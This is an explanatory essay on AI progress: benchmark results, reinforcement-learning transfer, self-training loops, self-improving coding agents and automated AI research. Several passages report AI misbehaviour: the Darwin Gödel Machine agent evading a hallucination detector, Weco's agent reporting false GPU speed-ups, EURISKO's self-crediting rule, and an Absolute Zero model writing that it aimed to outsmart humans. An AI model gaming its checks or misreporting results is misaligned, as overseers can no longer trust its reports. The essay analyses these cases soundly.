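ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing whether a model can learn from little experience. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, puts the model in a series of small game-like environments without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve every environment, and the model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with them.

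When the test came out in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July. On 3 September, the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 percent with its Standard harness and 99.9 percent with its Provider Adapter harness. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text available to it as it works.

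The 37-point gap comes entirely from the harness, the software around the model. The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the fair figure for comparing models because every model gets the same harness. The higher figure is relevant to what a customer could achieve with the whole system. But remembering what earlier actions revealed is a large part of learning a game, so a harness that manages the model's memory contributes to the ability being tested.

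Even 62.7 percent is a large improvement in six months, and it would be hard to explain if models could only repeat skills from training. But it isn't conclusive, because developers can generate simple games in large numbers and score them with a program, which makes this kind of learning well suited to RL. A model could become very good at working out small visual games without becoming better at learning a new job. We can't tell from either score how OpenAI trained the model, and the foundation says it does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

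### A comparison with professional fundraisers

Some evidence comes from work unrelated to software. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that recent models are good only at programming and mathematics, but it doesn't show that coding or mathematics training caused the improvement. Pretraining data contains a great deal of persuasive writing, and training on human preferences rewards answers that people like. Yin and colleagues found that open-ended conversation improved most with that kind of reward. Fundraising is also a short exchange of words with a clear outcome, which suits a language model better than, say, managing a charity for a year.

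### The argument for specialisation

Dwarkesh Patel infers from laboratories' spending that the gains are specialised. Laboratories buy or build environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. People don't need a separate course for every program they may use at work, because they can learn on the job. Patel argues that if models learned the same way, most of these environments would be unnecessary.

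Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argues in his *2025 LLM Year in Review* that RL with verifiable rewards sharply improves a model's abilities near the tasks it trained on, leaving its overall performance uneven. Benchmarks are usually designed to be checkable, so developers can build training environments that resemble them, and scores may then rise much faster than general usefulness. In an interview with Patel, Karpathy estimated that artificial general intelligence was about a decade away.

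Some experiments support this view. Coding practice barely improved tool use in the study by Wang and colleagues, and the small planning model that Belcamino and colleagues trained failed completely on unfamiliar types of problem.

But the spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. Suppose training on coding tasks improved a model's spreadsheet work half as much as training on spreadsheet tasks did. A laboratory that wanted its model to be good with spreadsheets would still buy spreadsheet tasks if they cost about the same as coding tasks. Employers also train capable people in the software their jobs require. The purchases show that direct training is worth its price, but gains from coding could still carry over substantially to other work.

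The comparison with people is stronger for the amount of practice. Wang and colleagues' model made more than 800,000 attempts (400 steps of 128 problems, with 16 attempts at each) to gain 9 points in tool use, and a person would need far fewer. A model can make up for slow learning if its developers can foresee which skills it will need, but not if the work depends on facts or methods specific to one workplace.

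### Whether enough variety produces general skill

The reply to the specialisation argument is that RL on varied tasks may produce general skills, as pretraining did. Developers once built separate systems for translation, summarisation and answering questions. Models trained to predict large amounts of varied text then learned to do all three without separate training for each. Similarly, training on only a few RL environments rewards tricks that work only there, but with thousands of different environments, a general method may be easier to learn than a separate trick for each.

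The office tasks are the best example so far of gains carrying over. They covered 27 categories, and a shortcut for one spreadsheet program would have helped with only a few of them. *CrossEnv* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on synthetic tasks that each span several environments. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 1.7 to 10.8 percent on a planning benchmark and from 14.4 to 23.6 percent on one for general assistants. It beat a competing method on three of four benchmarks with about a quarter as many training examples. Mehta and colleagues also mention earlier work at Surge in which training on single requests improved a model's memory for instructions over a long conversation by 22.1 points.

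Training on a mix of subjects doesn't always help. Hu and colleagues trained one model on equal shares of mathematics, code and knowledge questions. It gained 1.9 points in code but lost 3.6 in mathematics and also got worse at knowledge questions. The model was small and the mixture random, so a better-chosen mixture might work. Wang and colleagues had more success training one model on all five of their fields. It roughly matched the specialist models overall and took about 64 percent of the computing power needed to train five specialists separately and merge them. But every test field was also in the training mixture, so the result suggests that one model can perform evenly across the fields it was trained on, without showing that the gains carry over to new ones.

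Frontier models offer some indirect support for the variety argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, did nearly as well on disguised planning problems as on ordinary ones. Google hasn't disclosed which environments it trained the model on, so outsiders can't tell how unfamiliar the problems were. The same uncertainty applies to almost every claim of transfer in a commercial model.

The analogy with text also has a weakness. Pretraining data covers an enormous range of subjects because people had already written about them. A reinforcement learning environment needs a goal and a way to grade the result, and much of people's work has neither in a form a program can use. Even a very large collection of environments might therefore leave out the same kinds of judgement that small collections do.

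A developer could test the two views by excluding whole occupations from training, then increasing the number of kinds of environment while keeping the total number of rollouts fixed. Performance in the excluded occupations should keep rising if variety produces general skill, but level off early if training produces a collection of separate skills, apart from gains in shared habits such as checking one's work. The experiments described here involve at most about a hundred kinds of task, too few to show which result would appear with thousands.

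On present evidence, habits of work transfer better than specialised knowledge or technique, so training on human-written coding tasks can improve a model's office work, and perhaps its research work. It probably does not make training in other fields unnecessary. The supply of training environments therefore still limits progress, unless models can create good ones themselves.

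## Models that train on tasks and rewards of their own making

If models could write good training tasks and grade the answers themselves, the supply of human-written environments would no longer limit progress. This kind of training loop has four steps. A person, a program or the model itself proposes a task, the model answers it, one of the three judges the answer, and a training procedure adjusts the model's weights based on the judgement. In RL on human-written coding tasks, the model only answers, while in self-training it also proposes tasks or judges answers.

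STaR, a 2022 method, was an early step in this direction. A model wrote out its reasoning for questions with known answers, and the researchers then trained it on the attempts that reached the correct answer. As 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 points out, people still supplied the questions and answers. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), RRV, Dineen and colleagues tried STaR on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The model's average pass@1 on six mathematics tests rose from 11.1 to 13.0 percent, while its pass@64 stayed at 46.3 percent. STaR made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve, much as RL did in the experiments by Yue and colleagues.

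### Rewarding the majority answer

When nobody knows the right answer, the simplest way to judge a model's attempts is to take a vote among them. The model answers the same question several times, the most common answer counts as correct, and RL rewards the attempts that gave it.

Suppose a coat costs $80 after a 20 percent discount, and the question is what it cost before. The answer is $100, but it is tempting to add 20 percent to $80 and get $96. If five of eight attempts make this mistake, $96 wins the vote. Under the GRPO formula, each wrong attempt then gets an advantage of +0.77 and each correct one gets −1.29, so training makes the correct answer less likely. Later rounds might go like this:

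| Round | Attempts answering $96 | Attempts answering $100 | Average reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.625 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.875 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

After the third round every advantage is zero, so training on this question can no longer correct the mistake. A developer who looked only at the reward would see steady improvement. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

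The same mechanism explains why voting helps at first. For example, a model might answer 100 questions. On 60 of them, its most common answer is right, and it gives that answer half the time. On the other 40, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the right one 20 percent of the time. Its average score is 38 percent. If training makes it always give its most common answer, the score rises to 60 percent, although the model has learned nothing about the other 40 questions.

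On real mathematics problems, the early improvement can go further than this, because the votes become more accurate and give the next round better labels. But with prolonged training, performance suddenly collapses because the model learns to give the same final answer to almost every question, which produces perfect agreement. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists this collapse among the known risks of rewards that come from a model's own outputs.

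One way to prevent it is to take the votes from a frozen copy of the original model. Training then stays stable, and the model does about as well as it does when it learns from its own latest votes. This result counts against recursion, because if the improved model's votes were a much better training signal, the model trained on the frozen copy's votes should have done worse.

Other remedies change the reward. *RESTRAIN* penalises overconfident attempts and questions on which the model's answers agree too little. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the collapse to judging answers from only one point of view, so that consistent answers are mistaken for correct ones. Starting from some labelled problems also helps. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the model's own labels became more accurate over three rounds as it moved on to harder problems.

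### Tasks that an interpreter can check

Checking answers with a program is safer than using a vote, because the program's result doesn't change when the model becomes more confident. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which one model invents and solves tasks, and a Python interpreter does the checking. Each task consists of a short program, an input and the resulting output. The solver sees two of these, or a set of examples, and must work out what is missing.

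Take a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. Given the input 3, 1, 3, it returns 1, 3. The system can turn this into three forms of task:

- *Deduction.* The solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- *Abduction.* The solver sees the program and the output and finds an input that would produce it. The list 1, 3 is as good an answer as 3, 1, 3, so the interpreter runs the program on the proposed input and compares outputs.
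- *Induction.* The solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. The interpreter tests the result on further pairs that the solver hasn't seen.

The interpreter also checks each proposal before it becomes a task. The program must run without errors, avoid certain risky software packages, and return the same output when run twice. The model then attempts the task several times. The proposal earns no reward if the model always or never succeeds. Otherwise it earns 1 − *r*, where *r* is the share of attempts that succeed, so a task solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

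The table shows average scores on three coding tests and six mathematics tests, none of which used the three forms of task from training.

| Starting model | Coding before | Coding after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |

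Surprisingly, practice with programs helped mathematics much more than coding, probably in part because the Coder models had never learned to use their mathematical ability. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B is a useful check because Alibaba also released a version with conventional post-training. Averaged over coding and mathematics, Absolute Zero raised the base model's score from 39.8 to 46.8 percent, and Alibaba's post-trained version scored 46.7. A third version, which other researchers trained with RL on 57,000 mathematics problems that people had selected, scored 48.6.

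Training on self-invented tasks therefore improved this model about as much as conventional training did, without the human-written examples. That is impressive, but it doesn't show that self-training produces larger gains. The 7-billion-parameter Coder model is better evidence of that. It gained 15.2 points in mathematics from Absolute Zero, while two versions that another group trained on 22,000 human-curated coding problems gained 3.6 and 4.6.

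The same Coder model already scored 80.5 and 69.3 percent on two sets of short Python exercises before self-training, and scored only 83.5 and 69.6 percent afterward. These results support the suspicion that the much larger gain Hu and colleagues recorded for it on such exercises came from the format of its answers.

Training ran continuously, without separate rounds. On tests similar to the training tasks, the smallest Coder model seemed to level off after about 200 steps, while the two larger ones were still improving.

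Self-play SWE-RL, from researchers at Meta, applies the idea to whole software projects. A model inserts bugs into real repositories and learns to repair them. Tests, rather than a written request, define each bug. People contribute more than they do in Absolute Zero, because they wrote the repositories, but the tasks are much closer to a programmer's job than working out the output of a ten-line function.

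### Questions that stop making sense

Most subjects have no equivalent of a code interpreter to check answers. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on mathematics without any outside judge by combining questions the model wrote itself with majority voting. Two copies of the same model, a challenger and a solver, take turns training. The challenger learns to write questions while the solver is frozen. Its reward is highest when about half of the solver's answers agree, which should mean that the question is difficult but within the solver's reach, and it loses some reward for questions that resemble others in the batch. Then the challenger is frozen and the solver trains on the new questions, with the majority answer as the label.

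According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score by 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning. Huang and colleagues' project page lists smaller general reasoning gains after three rounds for Qwen3-8B-Base (3.81 points) and OctoThinker-3B (3.65).

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base for ten rounds. The model's average score on seven mathematics tests started at 46.2 percent and peaked at 49.1 percent in round three, a gain of only 2.9 points. By round ten it had fallen to 34.6 percent, more than 11 points below its starting score. *Agent0* (2025) also lists 49.1 percent for R-Zero with this model, so the two evaluations probably give similar scores for the trained model but different scores for the original.

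The researchers then took 200 questions from each of the first five rounds and used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge which were valid. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5 percent in round one to 39.5 percent in round five. R-Zero's filter, which keeps questions on which the solver's answers partly agree, made this worse. Only 27.6 percent of the questions it kept in round five were valid.

A faulty question can pass the filter. "Half the passengers get off at the first stop. How many remain?" has no answer without the number who got on. A solver will guess, and some of its guesses will match, so the question will look suitably difficult. The filter discards a sound question that the solver answers correctly nine times in ten, because it looks too easy.

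To test whether faulty questions cause the decline, Li and colleagues made two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. The remaining 507 were invalid in one version and repaired by GPT-5.6 Sol in the other. Training on the repaired set raised the model's score to 49.9 percent, while training on the faulty set left it at 46.5, barely above its starting score. The repairs may have improved the questions in other ways too, but the difference is large enough to suggest that validity matters.

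The other problem was repetition. In a sample from round five, three types of question made up 59.5 percent of the total. R-Zero's repetition penalty didn't catch this because it compares wording, and the challenger kept rewording the same question. R-Zero split the most common type into 22 groups. Each question's penalty equals its group's share of the batch, so splitting a type this way greatly reduces the penalty. If 66 questions in a batch of 200 are variants of one another, each should lose 0.33 of its reward, but if they are spread evenly over 22 groups, each loses only 0.015.

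Li and colleagues propose a fix called R-Quest, which first teaches the solver to recognise invalid questions, using labels from GPT-5.6 Sol. During self-training, the challenger loses reward if more than half of nine responses mark its question as invalid. A frozen copy of the original model also compares each question with eight others from the batch and rejects it if any of them is of the same type. If a share *p* of the batch is of that type, the question passes this check with a probability of about (1 − *p*)⁸, which is 43 percent when *p* is 0.1 and 6 percent when *p* is 0.3.

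With these checks, R-Quest kept Qwen3-4B-Base from collapsing, and the model reached its best score, 51.9 percent, in round ten. It had already reached 51.6 percent within the first five rounds, so the last five added only about 0.3 points.

Other remedies rely on some human input. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the challenger a few human-written problems as examples and mixes human problems into the solver's training. Absolute Zero doesn't need human problems to keep its tasks valid, because a program that runs has a definite output. However, running a program doesn't show whether the task is worth learning from.

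### How many rounds the gains last

Results from other fields vary, though most systems slow down within a handful of rounds.

| System | Field | Course of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Mathematics | Peaks in round 3, below the starting model by round 10 |
| R-Quest | Mathematics | Almost flat after round 5 |
| Dr. Zero | Answering questions with a search tool | Large early gains, then little or nothing |
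| RemoteZero | Finding places in aerial images | From 63.2% after round 1 to 71.3% after round 6, levelling off |
| MM-Zero | Questions about images | Still improving in round 5 |

*Dr. Zero* (2026) finds that its solver learns the main search and reasoning skills early in training and makes small refinements afterwards. In *MM-Zero* (2026), the clearest exception, a model with 8 billion parameters improved from 50.7 to 54.1 percent on visual mathematics in three rounds, and its average accuracy was still rising two rounds later. Five rounds are too few to tell where the improvement would have stopped, since R-Zero also appeared to be working well for its first three.

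*RemoteZero* (2026) attributes its plateau in accuracy to the fixed set of training data rather than to self-training itself, because accuracy continued to rise when the researchers kept doubling the amount of data. This is encouraging for anyone with plenty of unlabelled images, but the additional queries came from an existing dataset, so the loop needed more outside material to keep improving.

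### What the starting model brings

A "zero data" system still starts from a pretrained model, and Rahman and colleagues show how much the results depend on that model. They trained Qwen and Llama models with RL under three kinds of weak supervision: very few problems, partly wrong labels, and rewards computed from the model's own outputs.

A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on only eight mathematics problems kept improving for about 300 steps and gained 29.7 points on the MATH-500 test. It had seen a trillion extra tokens of mathematics in pretraining. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached its maximum training reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. The Llama models learned the training problems faster, but mostly by memorising the answers, and their written reasoning often didn't support the answers they gave. When half or more of the labels were wrong, Llama's mathematics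 results got worse but its training reward hardly changed, as one would expect of a model that memorises right and wrong labels equally well.

The difference between the two families depends on the task and can change with further training. Qwen also did badly on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. Rahman and colleagues gave a Llama base model more pretraining on mathematics and then trained it to imitate worked reasoning, after which it improved under all three kinds of weak supervision. Imitating solutions without the reasoning didn't work. Self-training therefore seems to depend on the model already reasoning soundly in the field, which it has to learn from pretraining and worked examples. This also fits the Absolute Zero results, where larger Coder models gained more.

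The worked examples can come from the model itself rather than a stronger one. RRV and colleagues had a Llama model solve school-level problems in up to 64 ways, following advice from George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, such as working backwards or splitting a problem into parts. The model wrote 128 solutions for each problem and approach. A program removed the wrong ones, and a reward model chose the one that best followed the approach. Training on the chosen solutions before RL raised pass@64 by 2.3 to 6.6 points on six mathematics tests, compared with RL alone.

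This method seems to have widened the range of problems the model could solve, since pass@64 rose, which did not happen with STaR alone. The variety of solutions was probably the reason, because training on several solutions per problem worked better than training on one solution each for more problems. *Better, Faster* describes the opposite danger, that a model trained on whatever it happens to solve gets mostly easy examples and few of the hard ones it most needs. But RRV and colleagues' method still depended heavily on people, who provided 7,473 questions with answers, the list of approaches and four worked examples of each approach.

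### What people still supply

| System | Who proposes tasks | What judges the answers | What else comes from outside the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | People | Known answers | The questions and answers |
| Majority-vote training | People | A vote among the model's answers | The questions |
| Absolute Zero | The model | A Python interpreter | Three forms of task, safety rules and one example program |
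| Self-play SWE-RL | The model | Tests | Working repositories |
| R-Zero | A copy of the model | A vote | The subject, the target difficulty and the penalty for repetition |
| R-Quest | A copy of the model | A vote, after a check for invalid questions | The subject, the target difficulty, a definition of repetition and labels from GPT-5.6 Sol |

People also supplied the pretrained model and the RL method in every case, and they decided when to stop training. Li and colleagues report the best round for each system, which they identified with tests that have known answers. Without such tests, someone running R-Zero could not have known to stop at round three, because the model's agreement with itself can keep rising while its accuracy falls.

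The loop also doesn't ensure safety. During Absolute Zero training, the Llama model once wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One strange passage is weak evidence of what a model would do, but Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need human oversight.

All of these systems became better at solving problems, at least for a while, but there is much less evidence that any became better at improving itself. Absolute Zero trains its model both to propose useful tasks and to solve them. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solving role, the 7-billion-parameter model still gained 5.6 of the 7 points it gained with both roles trained. This suggests that most of its progress did not come from better proposals, although the untrained proposer may have improved a little anyway, since it shares its weights with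 the solver. In R-Zero, the challenger wrote fewer valid questions after five rounds of training than it did at the beginning.

SEAL, a system from MIT that 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 describes, comes closest. Given a new passage, the model writes its own study material and can also choose settings such as the learning rate. The researchers train a copy of the model on that material, test it, and use RL to reward the study plans that worked best. After two rounds, accuracy on questions about new passages rose from 32.7 to 47.0 percent. Any sensible study material would produce some of that rise, so the more informative result is that a 7-billion-parameter model learned more from its own material than from material written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

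SEAL's model learned to prepare better training for itself. In the terms of Pu and colleagues, it improved *B*, the choices that govern how it learns, while people fixed *U*, the procedure that rewards better choices. Testing each training plan takes a lot of computation because it requires training and evaluating a model, and new training can overwrite what the model learned earlier. Agents that edit their own code avoid retraining, and some can also change parts of the improvement procedure.

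## AI systems that rewrite agents and training methods

An agent's harness is ordinary code, and so are the programs that train models. A language model that can edit code can therefore work on either, and the systems that do this all run much the same loop:

1. A model proposes a change to some piece of code.
2. The system runs the changed version.
3. A program scores the result.
4. The system keeps or discards the change, and later proposals build on the versions it kept.

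Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", an older design, was a program that could rewrite itself only after proving mathematically that the change would help. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 points out that such proofs are almost never possible in real engineering, so today's systems test each change instead. These systems keep any change that raises their score, whether or not it is an improvement.

Douglas Lenat ran into this problem with EURISKO, a 1981 program that wrote and revised its own problem-solving rules. As Zhao Zhimin recounts, EURISKO won a national space-battle tournament two years running. But one of its rules received nearly the highest usefulness rating without discovering anything. It added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something.

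### Agents that edit agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) applies self-improvement to a coding agent without changing the underlying model's weights. It keeps an archive of agent versions. In each round, DGM picks a version, which reads its own source code and logs of its failures and then rewrites itself. The new version attempts a set of coding problems and joins the archive if it still works. Low-scoring versions stay in the archive too, because their descendants sometimes score highest.

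The agent improved on two existing benchmarks, from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the Polyglot code-editing test. It had given itself more precise editing tools, better handling of long contexts, and a routine for writing several solutions and comparing them. Human engineers have been adding similar features to commercial coding agents.

The DGM experiments also tested whether agents became better at improving other agents. In one version, the agent that wrote the changes stayed fixed while the coding agents it modified could still improve. This version reached only 39.0 percent on SWE-bench, so a fixed improver was enough for 19 of the 30 points gained. The other 11 are evidence that later agents were better at improving agents.

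That is stronger evidence than most self-improvement experiments provide, but it is indirect. It compares the results of two long searches, which depend heavily on luck, rather than having an early and a late version revise the same third agent. People also chose the benchmarks and the search rules. When the goal was to reduce hallucinations, the agent sometimes evaded the program that detected them without making its answers more accurate.

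AIDE², from the start-up Weco, separates the two roles. An outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, which works on machine learning, heuristic algorithms and GPU kernels (small programs that run heavy calculations on graphics processors). According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), Weco published the results in July 2026, presenting them as the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement. The outer agent ran for eight days without supervision and made 100 rounds of changes. The system rejected about 90 percent of them and ended with seven successively better versions. On three benchmarks not used in the search, the final version beat one that Weco's engineers had tuned by hand for two years.

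Weco guarded against misleading scores more carefully than most. The agent can see a public score while it works, but Weco uses a private score to choose which versions to keep. Every round also gets the same computing budget, so a version can't win just by running longer. These precautions were needed because the original agent had reported many false speed-ups on the GPU tasks. Zhao Zhimin notes that hidden tests reduced this kind of cheating but did not eliminate it.

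Weco places self-improving systems on a scale of four levels:

- *Level 0.* The loop runs, but people make improvements faster.
- *Level 1.* The loop is a better investment than human engineering.
- *Level 2.* The improved agent is also a better improver.
- *Level 3.* Progress keeps accelerating on a fixed budget.

Weco claims only level 1. It tested for level 2 by using an improved version as the outer agent. The new outer agent made progress faster, but the inner agent ended up no better than before.

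Whether that makes it a better improver depends on how many rounds a developer can run. Suppose the old outer agent needs 30 rounds to raise a score by 10 points, the new one needs 15, and neither can raise it further. A developer limited to 15 rounds would get a higher score with the new one, but with 60 rounds both would reach the same score. The shared limit may come from the underlying model, which neither outer agent can change. All these results are Weco's own and still lack thorough independent replication.

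### An algorithm that helped train Gemini

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve edits algorithms instead of agents. The smaller Gemini Flash model proposes many changes, and the larger Gemini Pro contributes more considered ones. An automatic evaluator scores the changes, and an evolutionary search selects which to build on. The system only works on problems where a program can score the solutions, for example by their running time.

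AlphaEvolve made an important matrix multiplication kernel 23 percent faster, which shortened the overall training time of Gemini itself by about 1 percent. The kernel therefore took up only about 5 percent of the training time, so speeding it up could not have saved more than that.

Gemini therefore helped to speed up the training of its own successors, which is part of what recursive self-improvement requires. But a model that finishes training 1 percent sooner is no better at proposing changes. The time saved could improve the next model only if Google used it for more training, and 1 percent more training would make very little difference. METR (2026) also cautions that reports of AI contributions to AI research favour successes, and that the size of these contributions relative to human effort is hard to judge.

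### Rewriting the training algorithm

Improvements to the training algorithm might compound more than faster kernels do. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI4AI-Bench* that hardware limits how fast a kernel can become, while each further gain from data takes much more data than the last. A better learning rule makes every later training run more productive. Other developers have benefited from GRPO, for example, ever since researchers invented it.

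Their benchmark tests whether agents can make such improvements. It contains ten research repositories, each with a different kind of training algorithm. An agent has four hours and one GPU to improve the algorithm, and it can check its ideas against a quick approximate score any number of times. When time is up, the researchers keep only the code, run it from scratch for up to 12 hours, and score the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent could not access. They run and score the repository's original code the same way.

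A result equal to the original algorithm's scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1. In between,

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (share of the distance from the original to perfection that the agent closed)

One task is pruning, which means removing weights from a trained model while damaging it as little as possible. Results are measured by perplexity, which falls as a model predicts text better and would be 1 for perfect prediction. The original algorithm left a perplexity of 53.4, and the best submissions reduced it to 13.0. On a logarithmic scale, as is usual for perplexity, that closes 36 percent of the distance to 1, for a score of 0.42.

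Chi and colleagues tested 29 configurations of six models at various levels of reasoning effort. The average score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 0.250, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.191. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the agent did worse than the original algorithm or produced nothing usable. The table gives results for five of the ten tasks.

| Task | Original algorithm | Best submission | Configurations that beat the original (of 29) |
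|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation training of a small coding model (LiveCodeBench) | 12.7% | 13.8% | 2 |
| Training a small model on a larger one's guidance (AIME) | 43.6% | 44.9% | 5 |
| RL for an agent that solves puzzles | 17.0% | 100% | 17 |
| Averaging 72 image models (ImageNet-V2) | 68.6% | 70.1% | 28 |
| Pruning (perplexity, lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 27 |

The agents nearly always succeeded at averaging and pruning, the only two of the ten tasks that involve no training in their original form. An agent can finish either one within its four hours and see roughly how good the result is. With the coding model, an agent has to guess from short trials what a 12-hour run will produce, and almost every configuration failed to improve on the original.

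The agents that got perfect results on the puzzle task generated large numbers of puzzles, worked out the best move at every step, and trained the model to imitate those moves instead of using RL. This clever solution works only where a program can already find the best move, so it would not help anyone train a model to do research. Without this task, Opus 5's average falls from 0.250 to about 0.205.

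The overall scores also make the agents look worse than they may be. A score of 1 on the coding task would require a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve every LiveCodeBench problem after half a day of training, and no human researcher could train one to do that either. No people attempted the tasks under the same conditions, so the benchmark can't show how far the agents are behind human researchers.

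A separate language model classified 263 submissions by what the agent had changed. In 141 of them, the agent kept the learning method and adjusted things like the length of training, the learning rate or which saved version to keep. In the other 122, it changed how the model learned, for example by rewriting the objective or adding a new source of supervision. This second group averaged 0.226, against 0.126 for the first, although the gap narrows to 0.182 against 0.128 without the puzzle task. Stronger models also changed the learning method more often, so their general ability may explain part of the difference.

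Raising the agents' reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the share of submissions that changed the learning method from 8 percent to 64 percent, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Chi and colleagues cite a similar tendency to avoid larger changes in autoresearch, a set-up by Karpathy in which an agent edits a training script and tests each edit with a five-minute run. The agent did little more than tune settings, and conventional search programs did that better.

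### Speed contests and company tests

Agents do better when experiments are short and the target is fixed. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a given standard as quickly as possible. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 spent two weeks on a version scored by training steps rather than time. They made about 10,000 runs, averaging roughly 1.4 GPU-hours each. Opus reached the standard in 2,930 steps, compared with the best human result of 2,990.

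That is a 2 percent reduction, achieved using about 14,000 GPU-hours. Prime Intellect later wrote that agents in its earlier experiments had struggled to come up with new ideas, and that it was not strongly convinced that methods from such a contest would work in real model training.

METR compared the costs of human and AI work on the version of the contest that measures time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that a person needs about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, to make training 1 percent faster. Six AI models then tried to improve a recent record, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. METR calls the budget at which an agent and a person achieve equal gains the expenditure horizon. The agent is the better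 value only below this budget. Estimates of the horizon ranged from zero to $3,300, but METR considers its figure for human costs very uncertain.

Anthropic reports far larger gains on an internal test in which a model speeds up training code. Successive Claude models have raised the speed-up from about 3-fold to 52-fold. Prime Intellect describes Anthropic's automated test of AI research as optimising a model on ordinary processors, which suggests that the model being optimised is very small.

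A 52-fold speed-up is possible only if the original code is very inefficient. METR's agents started from the 78th record in a speedrun contest where volunteers had already cut training from about 45 minutes to a few minutes, and the agents could hardly improve on it. Anthropic's result is good evidence that its models have become much better at optimising code. But a leading laboratory's training code is presumably closer to the speedrun record than to the starting code in Anthropic's test, so the company shouldn't expect anything close to a 52-fold speed-up there.

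Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are a more ambitious case. Several agents work in parallel on weak-to-strong training, which means training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists the project among those where agents have beaten people, though the human comparison was limited. The agents worked on a real research problem over a long period, but people had chosen the problem, and a program scored each idea by how well the resulting model performed.

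OpenAI measures progress with a self-improvement index, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7 percent. The tasks include finding faults in research systems, optimising GPU kernels and training recipes, running experiments, and helping to improve another model. Zhao Zhimin points out that OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. The 16-point rise probably reflects real progress on some of these tasks. But if most of the weight is on tasks like kernel optimisation, a model could score well without being able to plan a research project. A score of 57.9 percent also does not mean that the model is more than halfway to recursive self-improvement.

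### Research without a given score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions without giving them a score to work toward. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how language models take on personalities and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike the data it was prepared for. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its running costs, GPU time for experiments, and unrestricted internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded Claude's papers as they would grade conference submissions.

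They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. David Africa, who graded the paper on personalities, called its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. The graders also found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own first attempts. The agents went wrong when deciding which ideas deserved more work.

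The agent studying personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist, and it never tried a new approach, although 110 hours remained. The grader objected that a few failed attempts don't prove that nothing would work.

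Reviewing tools had also pointed out many of the faults that the graders later found. One of them, a separate agent that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The authoring agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both stopped after spending less than half their money ($1,130 and $1,235, according to R&D World). GPT-5.6 Sol, which attempted the question about tables in a different harness, made the opposite mistake, spending its $3,000 in just over two days and having little left when it finally began testing an idea on a larger scale.

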